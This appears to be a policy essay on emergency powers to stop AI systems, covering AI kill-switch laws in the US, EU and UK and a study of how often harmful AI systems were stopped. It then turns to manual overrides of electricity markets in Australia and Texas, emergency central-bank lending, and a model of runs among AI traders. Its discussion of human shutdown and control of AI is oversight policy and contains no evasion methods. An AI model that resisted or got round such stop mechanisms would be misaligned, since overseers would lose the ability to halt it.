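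In early October 2026 the bill was still with a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. In an August interview, which his office summarised in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu called for Congress to pass it before the end of the year. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### European law and a British proposal

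The EU's AI Act gives the power to stop an AI system mainly to the people using it. Developers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include credit scoring but not trading systems, must provide a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets human overseers interrupt the system and bring it to a safe state. A business using such a system must suspend it if the business has reason to think the system poses a risk. The Act does not define a safe state, and an agent that manages payments would probably not be in one if it halted with a queue of unpaid bills.

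No public authority can use that stop button, as Perez points out. Authorities can instead require the product's operator to withdraw or recall it, which can include disabling copies already in use, and the operator may have up to 15 working days to respond. The European Commission can also require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The fine for refusing can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is a reasonable way to remove a defective product, but 15 working days is far too long for one that is moving money.

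In Britain, a proposed amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let the government close data centres and computer systems if an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. TechRound reported that Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed it with the backing of 11 MPs and the campaign group Control AI.

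| Power | Who could give the order | What must happen first | What the order reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive of June 2026 | Commerce Department | Not published | Foreign nationals' access to two models, in practice everyone's |
| US AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident | Models of large developers |
| EU AI Act | National authorities, or the Commission for general-purpose models | A finding of risk or a broken rule | Mainly whether the product stays on the market |
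| UK amendment (proposed) | Secretary of State | A catastrophic risk | Data centres and AI systems |

The British proposal could work against a system that its developer can no longer control, since cutting off the servers doesn't require the developer's cooperation. It would also let ministers act on a risk before an incident occurs. But many customers share a data centre, and UK financial firms depend heavily on a few cloud suppliers, so closing one site to stop one AI system could also stop the ordinary software of many banks. Ministers would need to know what else was running there before they gave the order.

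Few other countries have gone further. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding requirement to stop anything in only seven. South Korea lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown, but only to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, which would exclude most financial losses. Vietnam's authorities can require a company to suspend a system after a serious incident.

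### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez argues that the term "kill switch" is misleading because it suggests an engineering problem. Any stop requires answers to four questions: what people can technically stop and at which point, who may order it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. In June 2026, the first question had a clear answer because Anthropic could cut off access, and the dispute was over the other three.

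AI agents are hard to shut down because they depend on several parts that different companies often control: a model, the program that carries out the model's instructions, the tools that program can use, and the servers, chips and electricity they run on. If a developer shuts down its model after an agent has sent 500 payment instructions, the model will issue no more, but the bank will still process those 500 unless someone stops them there.

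To find out what happens in practice, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms that a non-profit maintains. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents under rules Perez had set in advance. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
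| Nothing | 972 |
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing the product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical stop inside the system | 32 |

Nothing stopped the system in about 80% of cases. That figure probably overstates the failure rate. It includes incidents in which the harm was over in an instant, such as a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. The database also contains only reported incidents, and a system that somebody quietly switched off in time is less likely to be reported.

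Of the 972 cases without a stop, Perez judged that someone could have used an existing stop in 340. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. Authority was missing even more often for economic harms, in 128 cases compared with 11 for technology. But for systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

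AI agents in markets and payments belong to both groups, since they cause economic harm and act largely on their own. Which pattern they would follow is unclear from the data. Only six of those 30 cases involved software agents, while 23 involved vehicles or robots. Much of the economic harm in the database came from fraud and similar abuses, which are weak evidence about market crashes.

The split between law and technology is the least reliable part of the study. In 80% of incidents, the two language models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez resolved the disagreements under set rules and rechecked 24 hard cases in which the models had agreed, changing five. There is no measure of how well the models agreed on whether law or technology was missing. Under one rule, deepfakes and other harmful AI-generated content spread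 through online platforms counted as legal gaps, although no reliable technology exists to screen out such content in advance. The firmer finding is that institutions, rather than built-in switches, were responsible for 209 of the 241 stops.

### Orders that expire

Perez proposes a public emergency power over the infrastructure that AI agents run on, which no law in the survey covers. A supervising agency could order companies that supply computing power, host models or carry agents' requests to interrupt a specified activity when this was necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. Unlike the American bill, the proposal would not make the agency wait for an incident. Each order would:

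- identify the activity to stop and limit disruption to other users
- state its reasons
- expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary
- set the conditions for restarting and name who could certify that the company had met them.

If a seven-day limit had applied in June 2026, the government would have had to justify its order again on 19 and 26 June. Anthropic's finding that other models could do the same thing would have been relevant both times. The company would also have known from the start what it had to fix.

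Publishing the reasons for an order might show attackers how to bypass a model's safeguards, so an agency could publish a summary and give the technical details only to the company and a reviewing court. A harder problem is that an order could expire while the danger continued, because the agency had been too busy with the emergency to prepare its case for renewal. A short automatic extension while a court considered the renewal would deal with that, though it would cause some delay for the company.

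The proposal would require all the companies needed to stop an AI system to agree on a plan before the system went into use. Perez would also require banks, hospitals and utilities to keep a minimum service going without AI. A bank would have to keep authorising essential payments, even if everything else had to wait.

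## Running an electricity market by hand

Perez would require utilities to keep a minimum service going without AI, and some electricity operators have had to work without their usual software. In June 2022, staff at Australia's market operator ran the national electricity market largely by hand for more than a week. In February 2021, Texas officials overrode their market software's prices for about three and a half days. Both emergencies lasted long enough to show how well people replaced the software and how they returned control to it.

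### How the software keeps the lights on

Every five minutes the dispatch program accepts the cheapest offers that will meet demand and sends each station a target for its output. When a power line is full, the price differs from place to place.

Suppose a city needs 700 megawatts, but the line from a region where power costs $50 per megawatt-hour can carry only 500. The program takes the other 200 from a local station that offers power at $300. The price in each place is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there, so it is $300 in the city and $50 in the exporting region. The high price encourages other local stations to start up and factories to use less power.

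The wires store almost no electricity, so stations must produce what customers are using at that moment. If they produce too little, their turbines slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal level of 50 hertz in Australia or 60 in Texas. If it drops far enough, stations disconnect to protect their equipment, which reduces supply further. According to the Supreme Court of Texas in *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC* (2024), the Texas grid can run at 59.4 hertz for up to nine minutes before it fails. On 15 February 2021 it spent just over four minutes at or below that level. Operators prevent a collapse by load shedding, which means cutting off some customers so that the remaining supply is enough for the rest.

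### Australia's price cap

Winter began early in eastern Australia in 2022, while coal deliveries were short and gas was unusually expensive. By 14 June, breakdowns and maintenance had shut down about 6,600 megawatts of capacity at large power stations, equal to a fifth of peak winter demand. The fullest account of what followed is *NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022* (2022), a report by the market operator, AEMO, on its own decisions.

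The spot price, the price for immediate delivery, could normally go as high as 15,100 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour. To protect buyers from a long run of extreme prices, the market's rules cap a region's price at $300 if its five-minute prices over the past seven days add up to more than a set threshold. The threshold was then $1,359,100, equivalent to an average price of about $674, more than twice the cap.

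Queensland crossed the threshold on the evening of 12 June. New South Wales, South Australia and Victoria followed the next evening.

The $300 cap was less than some stations' fuel cost. Gas had been trading at $30 to $50 a gigajoule since mid-May. At $40, a station that burns 10 gigajoules to make a megawatt-hour would pay $400 for gas and lose $100 on every megawatt-hour it sold at the cap. Its owner could apply for compensation, but the AEMC, the commission that writes the market's rules and assesses these claims, took about a year or longer to decide some of them. According to AEMO's chief executive, owners declared roughly a quarter of the mainland's generating capacity unavailable.

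Fuel shortages also contributed to the withdrawals, as some stations had so little coal or diesel that running one day would have meant stopping the next. But the first withdrawals came on 10 June, when prices were nearing the threshold for the cap and it was not yet in force. The Australian Energy Council's *AEMO Market Suspension Report* (2022) said the cap had "greatly inflamed" a tight situation. The council represents energy companies, which would benefit from a higher cap, but AEMO's records support its claim, since offers dropped again after each region's cap began.

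The cap also weakened the incentive to use less power. On 10 June, large users in New South Wales and Victoria had cut their consumption by about 630 megawatts, mostly because prices were high. The cap discouraged exports from Tasmania, which had no cap. Power bought there at a high price and sent through the Basslink undersea cable had to be sold at the capped price in Victoria, and on 14 June the cable's operator stopped sending it.

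The cap could end only when the seven-day total fell below the threshold, but that total used the prices the software would have set without a cap. The cap kept suppliers away, and with so few offers, those prices were above $10,000 in about 70% of intervals in Queensland and New South Wales. By 15 June the Queensland total had passed $9.7 million, seven times the threshold, so the cap stayed in force.

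### Why AEMO suspended the market

AEMO can order a power station to run. It directed stations to make about 3,500 megawatts available on 13 June and about 4,700 the next day. Without these orders and other emergency measures, supply would at times have fallen short by up to about a third of peak winter demand.

Staff worked out the orders largely by hand, using forecasts and calls to station owners, and entered them in the dispatch program as fixed limits. The limits soon conflicted. For example, if staff require a station to produce 300 megawatts while another limit allows only 250 to leave its area, no solution satisfies both. The program can usually relax a limit automatically. When that fails, staff resolve the conflict later to establish a price. They normally do this once or twice a year, but this time they had to do it for about 200 intervals in three days.

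At 2 p.m. on 15 June AEMO suspended the market in every region because it could no longer run the market as the rules required. Its procedures already defined when suspension was justified, and it had published a schedule of the prices that would apply, which was updated weekly and also capped at $300.

Staff now decided what most of the emergency supply would do, and still used the dispatch program to carry out their decisions. At first the program overrode their limits whenever a line was overloaded or reserves ran low. From about 16 June they switched to a stronger kind of limit, normally used for stations that are not following instructions. Each afternoon a planning team told station owners which units it would probably need the next day, so that the owners could arrange fuel. Staff once used scarce coal on a day with little wind because much more wind was forecast for the next day.

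AEMO narrowly avoided cutting off customers against their will during the crisis. On 13 June the line between Queensland and New South Wales carried more than its secure limit for about an hour, and on 17 June the mainland grid's frequency fell unusually low. Suspending the market did not bring sellers back. The usable capacity missing from the market rose from 1,000 to 3,000 megawatts on 13 June, before the suspension, to 6,000 to 11,000 megawatts on 21 June. Prices were still capped and stations that AEMO directed to run could receive compensation, so owners had little reason to offer capacity voluntarily.

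### Returning control in stages

Suspension got the market out of the trap the cap had created. The schedule's prices now counted towards the seven-day total, so the total fell as the previous week's extreme prices dropped out. The last caps ended at 4 a.m. on 23 June. AEMO then handed control back to the software in steps.

| Step | What the software did | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | Calculated test prices alongside the schedule | Published the conditions for ending the suspension |
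| 23 June, 4 a.m. | Set real prices again, with the market still formally suspended | Cancelled all remaining directions and watched the results |
| 24 June, 2 p.m. | Ran the market normally | Ended the suspension |

The last step required at least 24 hours of live operation. The software also had to be setting prices with few unresolved conflicts, the number of directions had to be manageable, and the original problems had to be unlikely to return within a day.

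The middle step exposed a fault that no test run had caught. On the morning of 23 June, the system published prices of zero for the services that keep the grid's frequency steady, although the dispatch program had calculated the prices correctly. The publishing software did not properly handle live prices while the market was suspended. AEMO worried that suppliers would withdraw. Staff corrected the later prices, but the rules did not let them correct those from the first four hours. If AEMO had ended the suspension when prices went live, it would have had less freedom to intervene again.

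The emergency measures cost about $231 million in compensation and contract payments, based on the figures in AEMO's *June 2022 NEM Events* (2023) and the AEMC's final awards. Of this, about $95 million went to stations whose costs exceeded the schedule's prices and $82 million to customers paid to use less electricity. Stations and pumps that AEMO directed received $18 million, and the AEMC awarded $36 million for losses under the cap. Electricity retailers paid most of the cost, in proportion to the energy they had bought. By June 2023, the charge in New South Wales equalled $54 for every megawatt-hour used during the event.

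### Texas raises the price

In Texas, the regulator, the state's Public Utility Commission, judged the software's price too low. The commission oversees the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), a non-profit organisation that runs the grid. Generators there earn money only for the power they produce, not for standing ready, so stations that rarely run depend on high prices during shortages. A formula raises the price as spare capacity shrinks, up to a limit that was 9,000 US dollars per megawatt-hour in February 2021.

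That month a winter storm froze almost half of the state's generating equipment. ERCOT ordered load shedding early on 15 February, and the outages eventually reached about 20,000 megawatts and affected some 4 million customers. Yet the price fell as low as about $1,200 that day. ERCOT thought the formula wrongly treated the reserves ERCOT had to hold back to keep the grid stable as a sign that the shortage was over. Customers who had been cut off also no longer counted as demand.

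The commission met that evening and ordered ERCOT to include the disconnected demand in its prices. It reasoned that when customers are losing power, scarcity is at its greatest, so the price should be at its highest. The first order also required ERCOT to correct earlier prices. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Second Order Directing ERCOT to Take Action* (2021), issued the next day, dropped that instruction.

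ERCOT carried out the order by typing an invented quantity into the price calculation. From 10:15 p.m. the program calculated prices as if another 19,000 megawatts had to be supplied, the amount ERCOT was then cutting off. Since that supply was not available, the program set the maximum price. According to London Economics International's *Analysis of ERCOT market prices during February 2021 winter storm event* (2021), the added quantity generally followed the size of the outages until 8:45 p.m. on 17 February. ERCOT then fixed it at 20,000 megawatts. Under the earlier method, it would have fallen to zero when the last customers were reconnected. ERCOT ended the last outage order at 11:55 p.m., but the price stayed at the cap until 9 a.m. on 19 February, 33 hours later (32 by the market monitor's count).

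The same analysis estimated what prices would have been without the commission's orders:

| Day in February 2021 | Average price charged | Estimate without the orders |
|---|---|---|
| 15th, from 10:15 p.m. | $9,000 | $5,168 |
| 16th | $9,000 | $4,194 |
| 17th | $9,000 | $2,614 |
| 18th | $9,000 | $758 |
| 19th, until 9 a.m. | $8,840 | $965 |

Vistra paid for the analysis, and its subsidiary Luminant was suing to overturn the orders. The method is straightforward, since it removes ERCOT's adjustments and repeats the price calculation with published data. But it can't show how power stations and factories would have behaved if prices had been lower.

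### Was the extra day and a half justified?

Bill Magness, then ERCOT's chief executive, told state senators that keeping the price at the cap was "a judgment call". He feared that the cold mornings of 18 and 19 February would bring new outages (Watson 2021). The commission's chairman, Arthur D'Andrea, said that large factories were still being asked to limit their use and were selling the power they had bought in advance. A lower price might have led them to restart too soon.

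Those risks were real, but paying the factories directly to stay off would probably have cost much less than setting the price of all power at $9,000. Potomac Economics, which monitors the market for the commission, objected at the time. It later pointed out that ERCOT had a surplus of stations online, offering power far below $9,000.

The cost of the extension depends on whether one counts all the power sold or only the power bought at the spot price. The monitor first said the extension had overpriced energy by $16 billion, which it calculated by multiplying the excess price by all the power sold. But many buyers had their own power stations or had fixed their price in advance. A retailer that supplied 1,000 megawatt-hours on 18 February and had already bought 900 was exposed to the spot price only for the other 100. Using the estimates above, the excess price cost it about $824,000, not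 the $8.2 million it would have cost on all 1,000.

After allowing for such positions, Potomac Economics (2021) estimated that correcting the prices would move about $4.2 billion between companies. About $1 billion of that was payments to stations for energy they had neither produced nor needed to produce. The monitor considered these payments especially harmful because even retailers that had bought all their power in advance had to pay a share. It also recommended another $900 million of corrections to the prices of reserves during the storm.

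### The refusal to change the prices afterwards

On 5 March the commission declined to correct the energy prices. D'Andrea argued that people had made decisions based on them and that it was "nearly impossible to unscramble this sort of egg" (Watson 2021). Companies had also bet on those prices, or insured against them, in futures contracts due for final settlement that afternoon. A correction meant to help consumers might therefore have bankrupted a town's utility. Six days later the monitor acknowledged that correcting energy prices would have more unintended effects now that many of those contracts had settled. It still wanted the commission to at least cancel the payments for unneeded energy.

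Delay therefore largely decided whether the prices would be corrected. The monitor did not formally recommend the correction until 4 March, two weeks after the price came down, and the commission rejected it the next day. Twenty-eight of the state's 31 senators wanted the money returned, and a bill (Texas Legislature, 2021) would have required new prices by 20 March, but the House did not agree. Lawmakers instead gave companies access to cheap long-term loans so that customers would pay the costs gradually (Texas Tribune, 2023). Some utilities went bankrupt, and all three commissioners resigned.

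### What the courts decided

Luminant, which both generates and buys power, said it lost a net $1 billion buying at $9,000. In March 2023, the Texas Court of Appeals held in *Luminant Energy Company LLC v. Public Utility Commission of Texas* that the orders exceeded the commission's powers, because state law favors competition over regulation in setting prices.

The Texas Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2024. The law requires competitive methods only "to the greatest extent feasible" and also makes the commission responsible for a reliable grid. The court said it was the commission's job to decide when reliability must take priority over competition, and it refused to consider whether the higher price had helped save the grid. It also accepted emergency orders that the commission had posted online but never filed with the state's official register, because the orders would have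 expired before formal publication.

The Supreme Court of Texas limited emergency powers in one respect by rejecting the commission's argument that the case was pointless because its orders had already lapsed. It reasoned that otherwise nobody could ever challenge a short-term rule. The court ruled on the orders, but not on ERCOT's choice to keep the price at the cap after the outages ended. The law firm Reed Smith concluded that the authorities could still recalculate the market's prices but did not have to.

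Suing the operator is harder still. In June 2023 the Texas Supreme Court gave ERCOT the legal protection of a government body, in a ruling that covered a claim by San Antonio's utility over storm prices (OK Energy Today, *ERCOT wins Supreme Court support in lawsuits stemming from 2021 winter storm Uri*, 2023). Bloomberg Law's *Texas Grid Didn’t Take Entrust’s Customer Contracts, Judge Rules* (2025) reports that a failed retailer's $300 million case had shrunk to one claim of gross negligence by December 2025. In March 2026 the court also ended the suits that tens of thousands of residents and small businesses had brought against power generators over the outages (Texas Tribune, 2026).

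### Fixed prices and ways out

Australia fixed its price too low and drove sellers away, while Texas kept charging buyers shortage prices after the shortage had passed. Neither price adjusted as conditions changed. Linking the price to fuel costs would have helped in Australia, but the Texas rules show that a fuel-linked cap also needs a fixed maximum. After a long run of high prices, those rules replaced the $9,000 limit with one that was meant to be lower but could be set at 50 times the price of gas. On 17 February gas cost about $359 per million British thermal units, so the "low" limit would have been $17,957, by S&P Global's calculation, if the commission had not suspended it two days earlier.

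AEMO was better prepared than Texas, with a written standard for suspension, a published price schedule and rules for compensation. But it had no plan for when prices reached the threshold and no proper tools for scheduling stations that were running out of fuel. In its review, it committed to developing both. The Texas commission wrote its order after a short emergency meeting, without a separate end date or a test for returning to normal prices. The order tied the higher price to the outages, but ERCOT kept the price up because it treated the wider emergency as the condition.

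A second Texas power also outlasted its purpose. On 21 February 2021, the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order Directing ERCOT to Take Action and Granting Exception to ERCOT Protocols* (2021) let ERCOT depart from its market rules at its "sole discretion". ERCOT used this power regularly until the end of March but in only two circumstances from April, according to the commission's *Order Rescinding Order Directing ERCOT to Take Action*. The power had no sunset clause, so it remained until the commission withdrew it. Texas has since tightened its procedures with a 2023 law that lets the commission give ERCOT spoken orders in an emergency but requires it to first define an emergency and set out a process.

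### Skills that fade when software does the work

People who take over from an AI system may have minutes to learn the job, where Australia's staff had days, and they may never have done the work themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they still rely on people for the parts they cannot automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

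Automation makes both jobs harder. Physical and mental skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched a screen for years may be a beginner again when the alarm sounds. Few people can concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. A good automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. The operator then has to take over in an unusual situation that calls for more skill than ordinary work. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because operators so rarely get to practise on them.

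The Australian case fits part of this argument. Staff normally settled conflicts in the dispatch program once or twice a year at most, and AEMO later recommended that companies train their operators for rare modes such as suspension. But there is no evidence that AEMO's staff had lost their skills. They faced more conflicts than any team could have settled, even with more practice.

Even skilled people need time to understand the situation. Bainbridge noted that control room workers sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over an AI agent's trades or payments also needs time to get oriented, so the system should first drop to a safe, limited mode that needs no decisions. It should also show its current positions, what it was about to do and how close it had been to its limits.

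Regular manual work would maintain operators' skills, and Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process themselves for a short period in each shift. On a payments desk, staff could release one hour's payments a day while the agent only recommends. Simulators help with known faults, but staff can't rehearse failures that nobody has imagined. To handle those, they need a general understanding of the system, which they get mainly by running it.

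Companies that automate now may overestimate how well this will work. Bainbridge warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they gained by running it manually, and that their successors will lack those skills. A bank that gives its cash management to an AI agent this year will have former cash managers watching it. If it hires only supervisors after that, in ten years there may be nobody on duty who has ever done the job.

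AEMO's dispatch program works from an explicit list of offers and limits, so staff could change an entry and let the program balance the rest. An agent built on a language model has no such list, and telling it to "be more careful" may change its behaviour in ways nobody can predict. A firm's simple fallback program should therefore have limits that staff can read and change.

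## Emergency lending as an override

Staff could run Australia's electricity market by hand because the power stations were still there. In a financial panic, every trade and payment may go through as programmed while the firms behind them run out of cash. The override then has to supply money, which is the job of the lender of last resort, usually a central bank, which lends when private lenders won't.

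### How a run breaks a sound bank

A hypothetical bank owes its depositors 100. It has 20 in cash and loans that will bring in 90 if it waits for borrowers to repay, but only 50 if it sells them at once. If it waits, its assets come to 110, which covers the deposits and leaves 10 for the owners. Withdrawals of 15 do no harm, because the bank can pay them from its cash. If all the depositors ask for their money today, it can raise only 70, and it fails.

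A run can destroy the bank long before every depositor withdraws. Suppose the bank can sell any part of its loans at the same discount. If depositors withdraw 32.5, it pays 20 from cash and sells a quarter of its loans to raise the other 12.5. It then has loans of 67.5 and deposits of 67.5, and any further sale makes it insolvent. So a depositor who expects a third of the others to leave should leave too, however good the loans are.

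A central bank can end the run by lending 80 against the loans. The bank can then pay every depositor without selling anything, collect 90 as borrowers repay, and return the 80 with interest. It often won't need to borrow that much, because depositors who know the money is available have less reason to withdraw theirs.

The same help does harm if the bank is already insolvent. Suppose its loans are really worth 75, and the central bank lends eight-ninths of that, about 66.7. With its cash, the bank can pay out 86.7, so the first depositors to withdraw are paid in full. Those owed the last 13.3 have only about 8.3 to share and lose more than a third of their money. If regulators had closed the bank before the run and waited for the loans to pay off, every depositor would have lost 5%.

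### The rules of Thornton and Bagehot

Henry Thornton, a British banker and member of Parliament, worked out most of this doctrine in 1802. According to Humphrey's *Lender of Last Resort* (1989), a history from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Thornton thought the central bank's duty was to the whole market rather than to any one bank. It should let a badly run bank fail and lend freely to stop the panic from spreading. Thornton also described moral hazard, which is taking more risk because someone else is expected to bear the loss. He thought relief should not be so generous that reckless bankers escape the consequences, or so slow that everyone else suffers.

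Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, gave the doctrine its best-known form in *Lombard Street* (1873). He wrote that the central bank should charge a very high rate of interest in a panic, and lend at that rate on all good security to as many people as ask. Good security meant whatever lenders ordinarily accept, even if nobody would buy it that day. Refusing someone who has good security is the surest way to spread alarm, because the news gets round the market within half an hour.

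The Bank of England had learned this slowly. In the panic of 1825 it first tried to protect its reserve by lending as little as possible, which made the panic worse, and then lent by every means it could find. In 1866, after the finance house Overend and Gurney failed, it lent £13 million in a few days from a starting reserve of £5.8 million, and the government had to step in. An 1844 law limited how many banknotes the Bank could issue, and governments relaxed that limit in all three panics after the law passed. By 1873, Bagehot wrote, everyone expected them to do so again.

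Bagehot meant the high rate as a fine on people who borrow out of needless fear. It also works as a trigger for emergency lending. If banks can borrow from one another at 5% and the central bank charges 7%, they have no reason to borrow from the central bank. When panic pushes the market rate to 10%, or lenders disappear, banks turn to the central bank without an official having to declare an emergency or an index having to reach a threshold.

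Humphrey says a high rate can also serve as a test of solvency, since a bank that can't borrow more cheaply elsewhere may be one that other lenders distrust. The test is least reliable in a severe panic, when lenders refuse sound banks too. A high rate can also deter sound banks, because borrowing at it may make them look weak.

Bagehot's main complaint was that nobody knew which assets the Bank would accept in a panic. He thought railway bonds were as safe as commercial bills, but no one could say whether the Bank would lend against them. He wanted the Bank to decide this beforehand, because he thought confidence that help would come was the best remedy for a panic.

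### Section 13(3) and what Congress took away

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, routinely lends to banks. Its power to lend to anyone else in an emergency comes from Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in July 1932. Circumstances must be "unusual and exigent", at least five members of the Fed's board must vote for the lending, and borrowers must provide collateral and show that they can't get adequate credit elsewhere. The Fed made only 123 of these loans in the first four years, worth $1.5 million in all, according to Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*.

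In 2008 the Fed used its emergency power to lend to financial firms other than banks for the first time since the 1930s. It created six broad programmes and used five of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020). Its help for single firms was more controversial. The Fed used the same power to lend in support of JPMorgan's purchase of the investment bank Bear Stearns and to rescue the insurer AIG, according to Business Law Today's *Revised Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act*.

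Congress narrowed the power in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Fed may now lend outside its normal channels only through a programme that is open to a broad group and approved by the Treasury Secretary (Federal Reserve, 2015). It can't lend to insolvent borrowers or set up a programme to save one company from bankruptcy. Under the Fed's detailed rule, a programme must have at least five eligible borrowers, charge an interest rate above the normal market rate, and end after one year unless the board and the Treasury Secretary renew it.

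Congress's definition of insolvency mainly covered firms already in bankruptcy or a similar process. The Federal Reserve told Senator David Vitter, one of its critics, in a letter that its rule would also exclude firms that had generally not paid their undisputed debts over the previous 90 days, and any others it judged insolvent. A firm can keep paying its bills until it collapses, so the Fed's judgment still matters more than the 90-day test.

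Jerome Powell, who chaired the Fed in 2020, had opposed further limits because he thought it must be able to respond "flexibly and nimbly". The limits of 2010 did not stop the Fed acting quickly in the pandemic. On 23 March 2020 it announced that it would buy corporate bonds, through programmes that could hold up to $750 billion. Companies could borrow more cheaply almost at once, although the Fed bought nothing until May and ended up holding only about $14 billion. Other support arrived in the same weeks, so the announcement doesn't explain all of the improvement, but the episode fits Thornton's view that the expectation of help can have much of the effect of the help itself.

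### The terms of the AIG rescue

AIG had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage bonds. When rating agencies downgraded it on 15 September 2008, its contracts required it to hand over billions of dollars in collateral that it couldn't raise. The next day the Fed offered to lend it up to $85 billion. The interest rate was 8.5 percentage points above the rate banks charged one another, and the government would take 79.9% of the company. AIG's directors had a few hours to choose between the loan and bankruptcy, and they chose the loan.

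Starr International, a large shareholder led by AIG's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, sued the government. In June 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that Section 13(3) allowed the Fed to charge interest but not to take ownership. He also found the loan's terms harsher than those the Fed had offered other institutions. But he awarded Starr nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless.

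In May 2017 an appeals court threw out the finding against the government. It held that any claim belonged to AIG itself, whose board had decided in 2013 not to join the suit. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year, so whether the Fed may demand shares in return for an emergency loan remains unsettled. The same obstacle to a ruling could arise in any rescue, because the company with the right to sue owes its survival to the lender.

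There was a good economic reason to take the shares: a lender who may lose billions if the rescue fails should gain if it succeeds, and owners who keep the gains will run the same risks again. But that doesn't settle whether a power to lend includes a power to own. The harsh terms also applied only to AIG's shareholders, who were not the only group that had misjudged the company. The banks that had bought AIG's protection had been well placed to check whether it could pay, yet in November 2008 the New York Fed arranged for them to receive the full face value of their bonds.

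The government gained about $22.7 billion on the AIG rescue. That doesn't prove AIG was solvent on the night of the loan, since the rescue and later support for the whole financial system raised the value of its assets. Terms written in a few hours for one company were bound to look too generous or too harsh. The Fed couldn't make that loan under current law.

### The gilt purchases of 2022

The Bank of England faced a different problem in September 2022. Many British pension schemes had borrowed to buy gilts (British government bonds) through funds that had to keep their debts within set limits. Suppose a fund has £1 of its own money and £2 of debt, invested in £3 of long-dated gilts. A rise of one percentage point in the interest rate on such bonds can cut their price by about 20%, or 60p. The fund then has £2.40 of gilts and only 40p of its own money. To get back to £3 of gilts for every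 £1 of its own, it must find another 40p or sell half its gilts.

The government announced large unfunded tax cuts on 23 September, and gilt prices fell sharply. Pension schemes needed days to raise cash and send it to the funds, so the funds sold gilts, which pushed prices down further and led to more sales. On 28 September the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day for 13 working days. The interest rate on 30-year gilts fell by about a percentage point that day.

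The Bank kept the intervention narrow, buying only the kinds of gilt the funds were being forced to sell and later adding inflation-linked ones. It set a minimum rate of return and refused offers below it, and on 4 October it bought nothing. The Treasury agreed to cover any losses. In total the Bank bought £19.3 billion of gilts, under a third of the £65 billion it had first allowed for, and it had sold them all at a profit by January 2023.

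The end date was controversial. When prices fell again in the second week of October, the industry pressed for more time, and Bailey told the funds they had three days left. The deadline was meant to reduce moral hazard, but it also gave the funds a reason to raise cash while they had time. In addition, the Bank had been about to start selling gilts to fight inflation, and open-ended buying would have worked against that.

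It is harder to say that the deadline itself worked. On 14 October, the day the purchases ended, the prime minister dismissed the finance minister. Three days later his successor reversed most of the tax cuts, and gilt prices recovered. If the government had kept the tax cuts, the Bank might have had to choose between breaking its promise to stop buying and letting the selling resume.

The Bank bought bonds partly because it had no ready way to lend to the funds. In January 2025 it opened a facility for such lending. Insurers, pension schemes and their funds can sign up in advance, and when the gilt market is in serious trouble, the Bank can choose to switch the facility on and lend them cash against gilts.

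### A model of runs among AI systems

The selling in 2022 took days, partly because people had to approve transfers of cash. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) examines what happens when software makes such decisions. In its model, human and AI traders must each choose after a shock whether to stay or to run, which means selling or withdrawing funding. A crisis happens if the share who run reaches the system's resilience, θ.

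Running pays nothing. Staying costs c, and pays b if there is no crisis. Each trader sees only an imperfect signal of θ. A trader right on the borderline can't tell how many others will run, so treats every share from zero to all as equally likely. The chance that too few run to cause a crisis is then θ, and staying breaks even when θ × b = c. The threshold is:

θ* = c / b

With a cost of 4 and a payment of 10, any system with resilience below 0.4 suffers a run. That includes systems that would have survived if only a third of traders had panicked.

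To add speed, the model assumes that a human who tries to run gets out in time with probability p, while an AI system always does. If μ is the share of AI traders, the threshold becomes:

θ* = (c / b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

Slow traders who try to withdraw and fail leave their money in the system, so they do less damage. As AI replaces them, more money can leave, and a more resilient system can fail. The table uses the same costs and a 50% chance that a human gets out, and it treats the example bank as the whole system. That bank has a resilience of 0.325 because it becomes insolvent if withdrawals exceed 32.5% of deposits.

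| Share of AI traders | Run threshold | The example bank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | Survives |
| Half | 0.30 | Survives |
| Three-quarters | 0.35 | Suffers a run |
| All | 0.40 | Suffers a run |

Nothing about the bank has changed from one row to the next.

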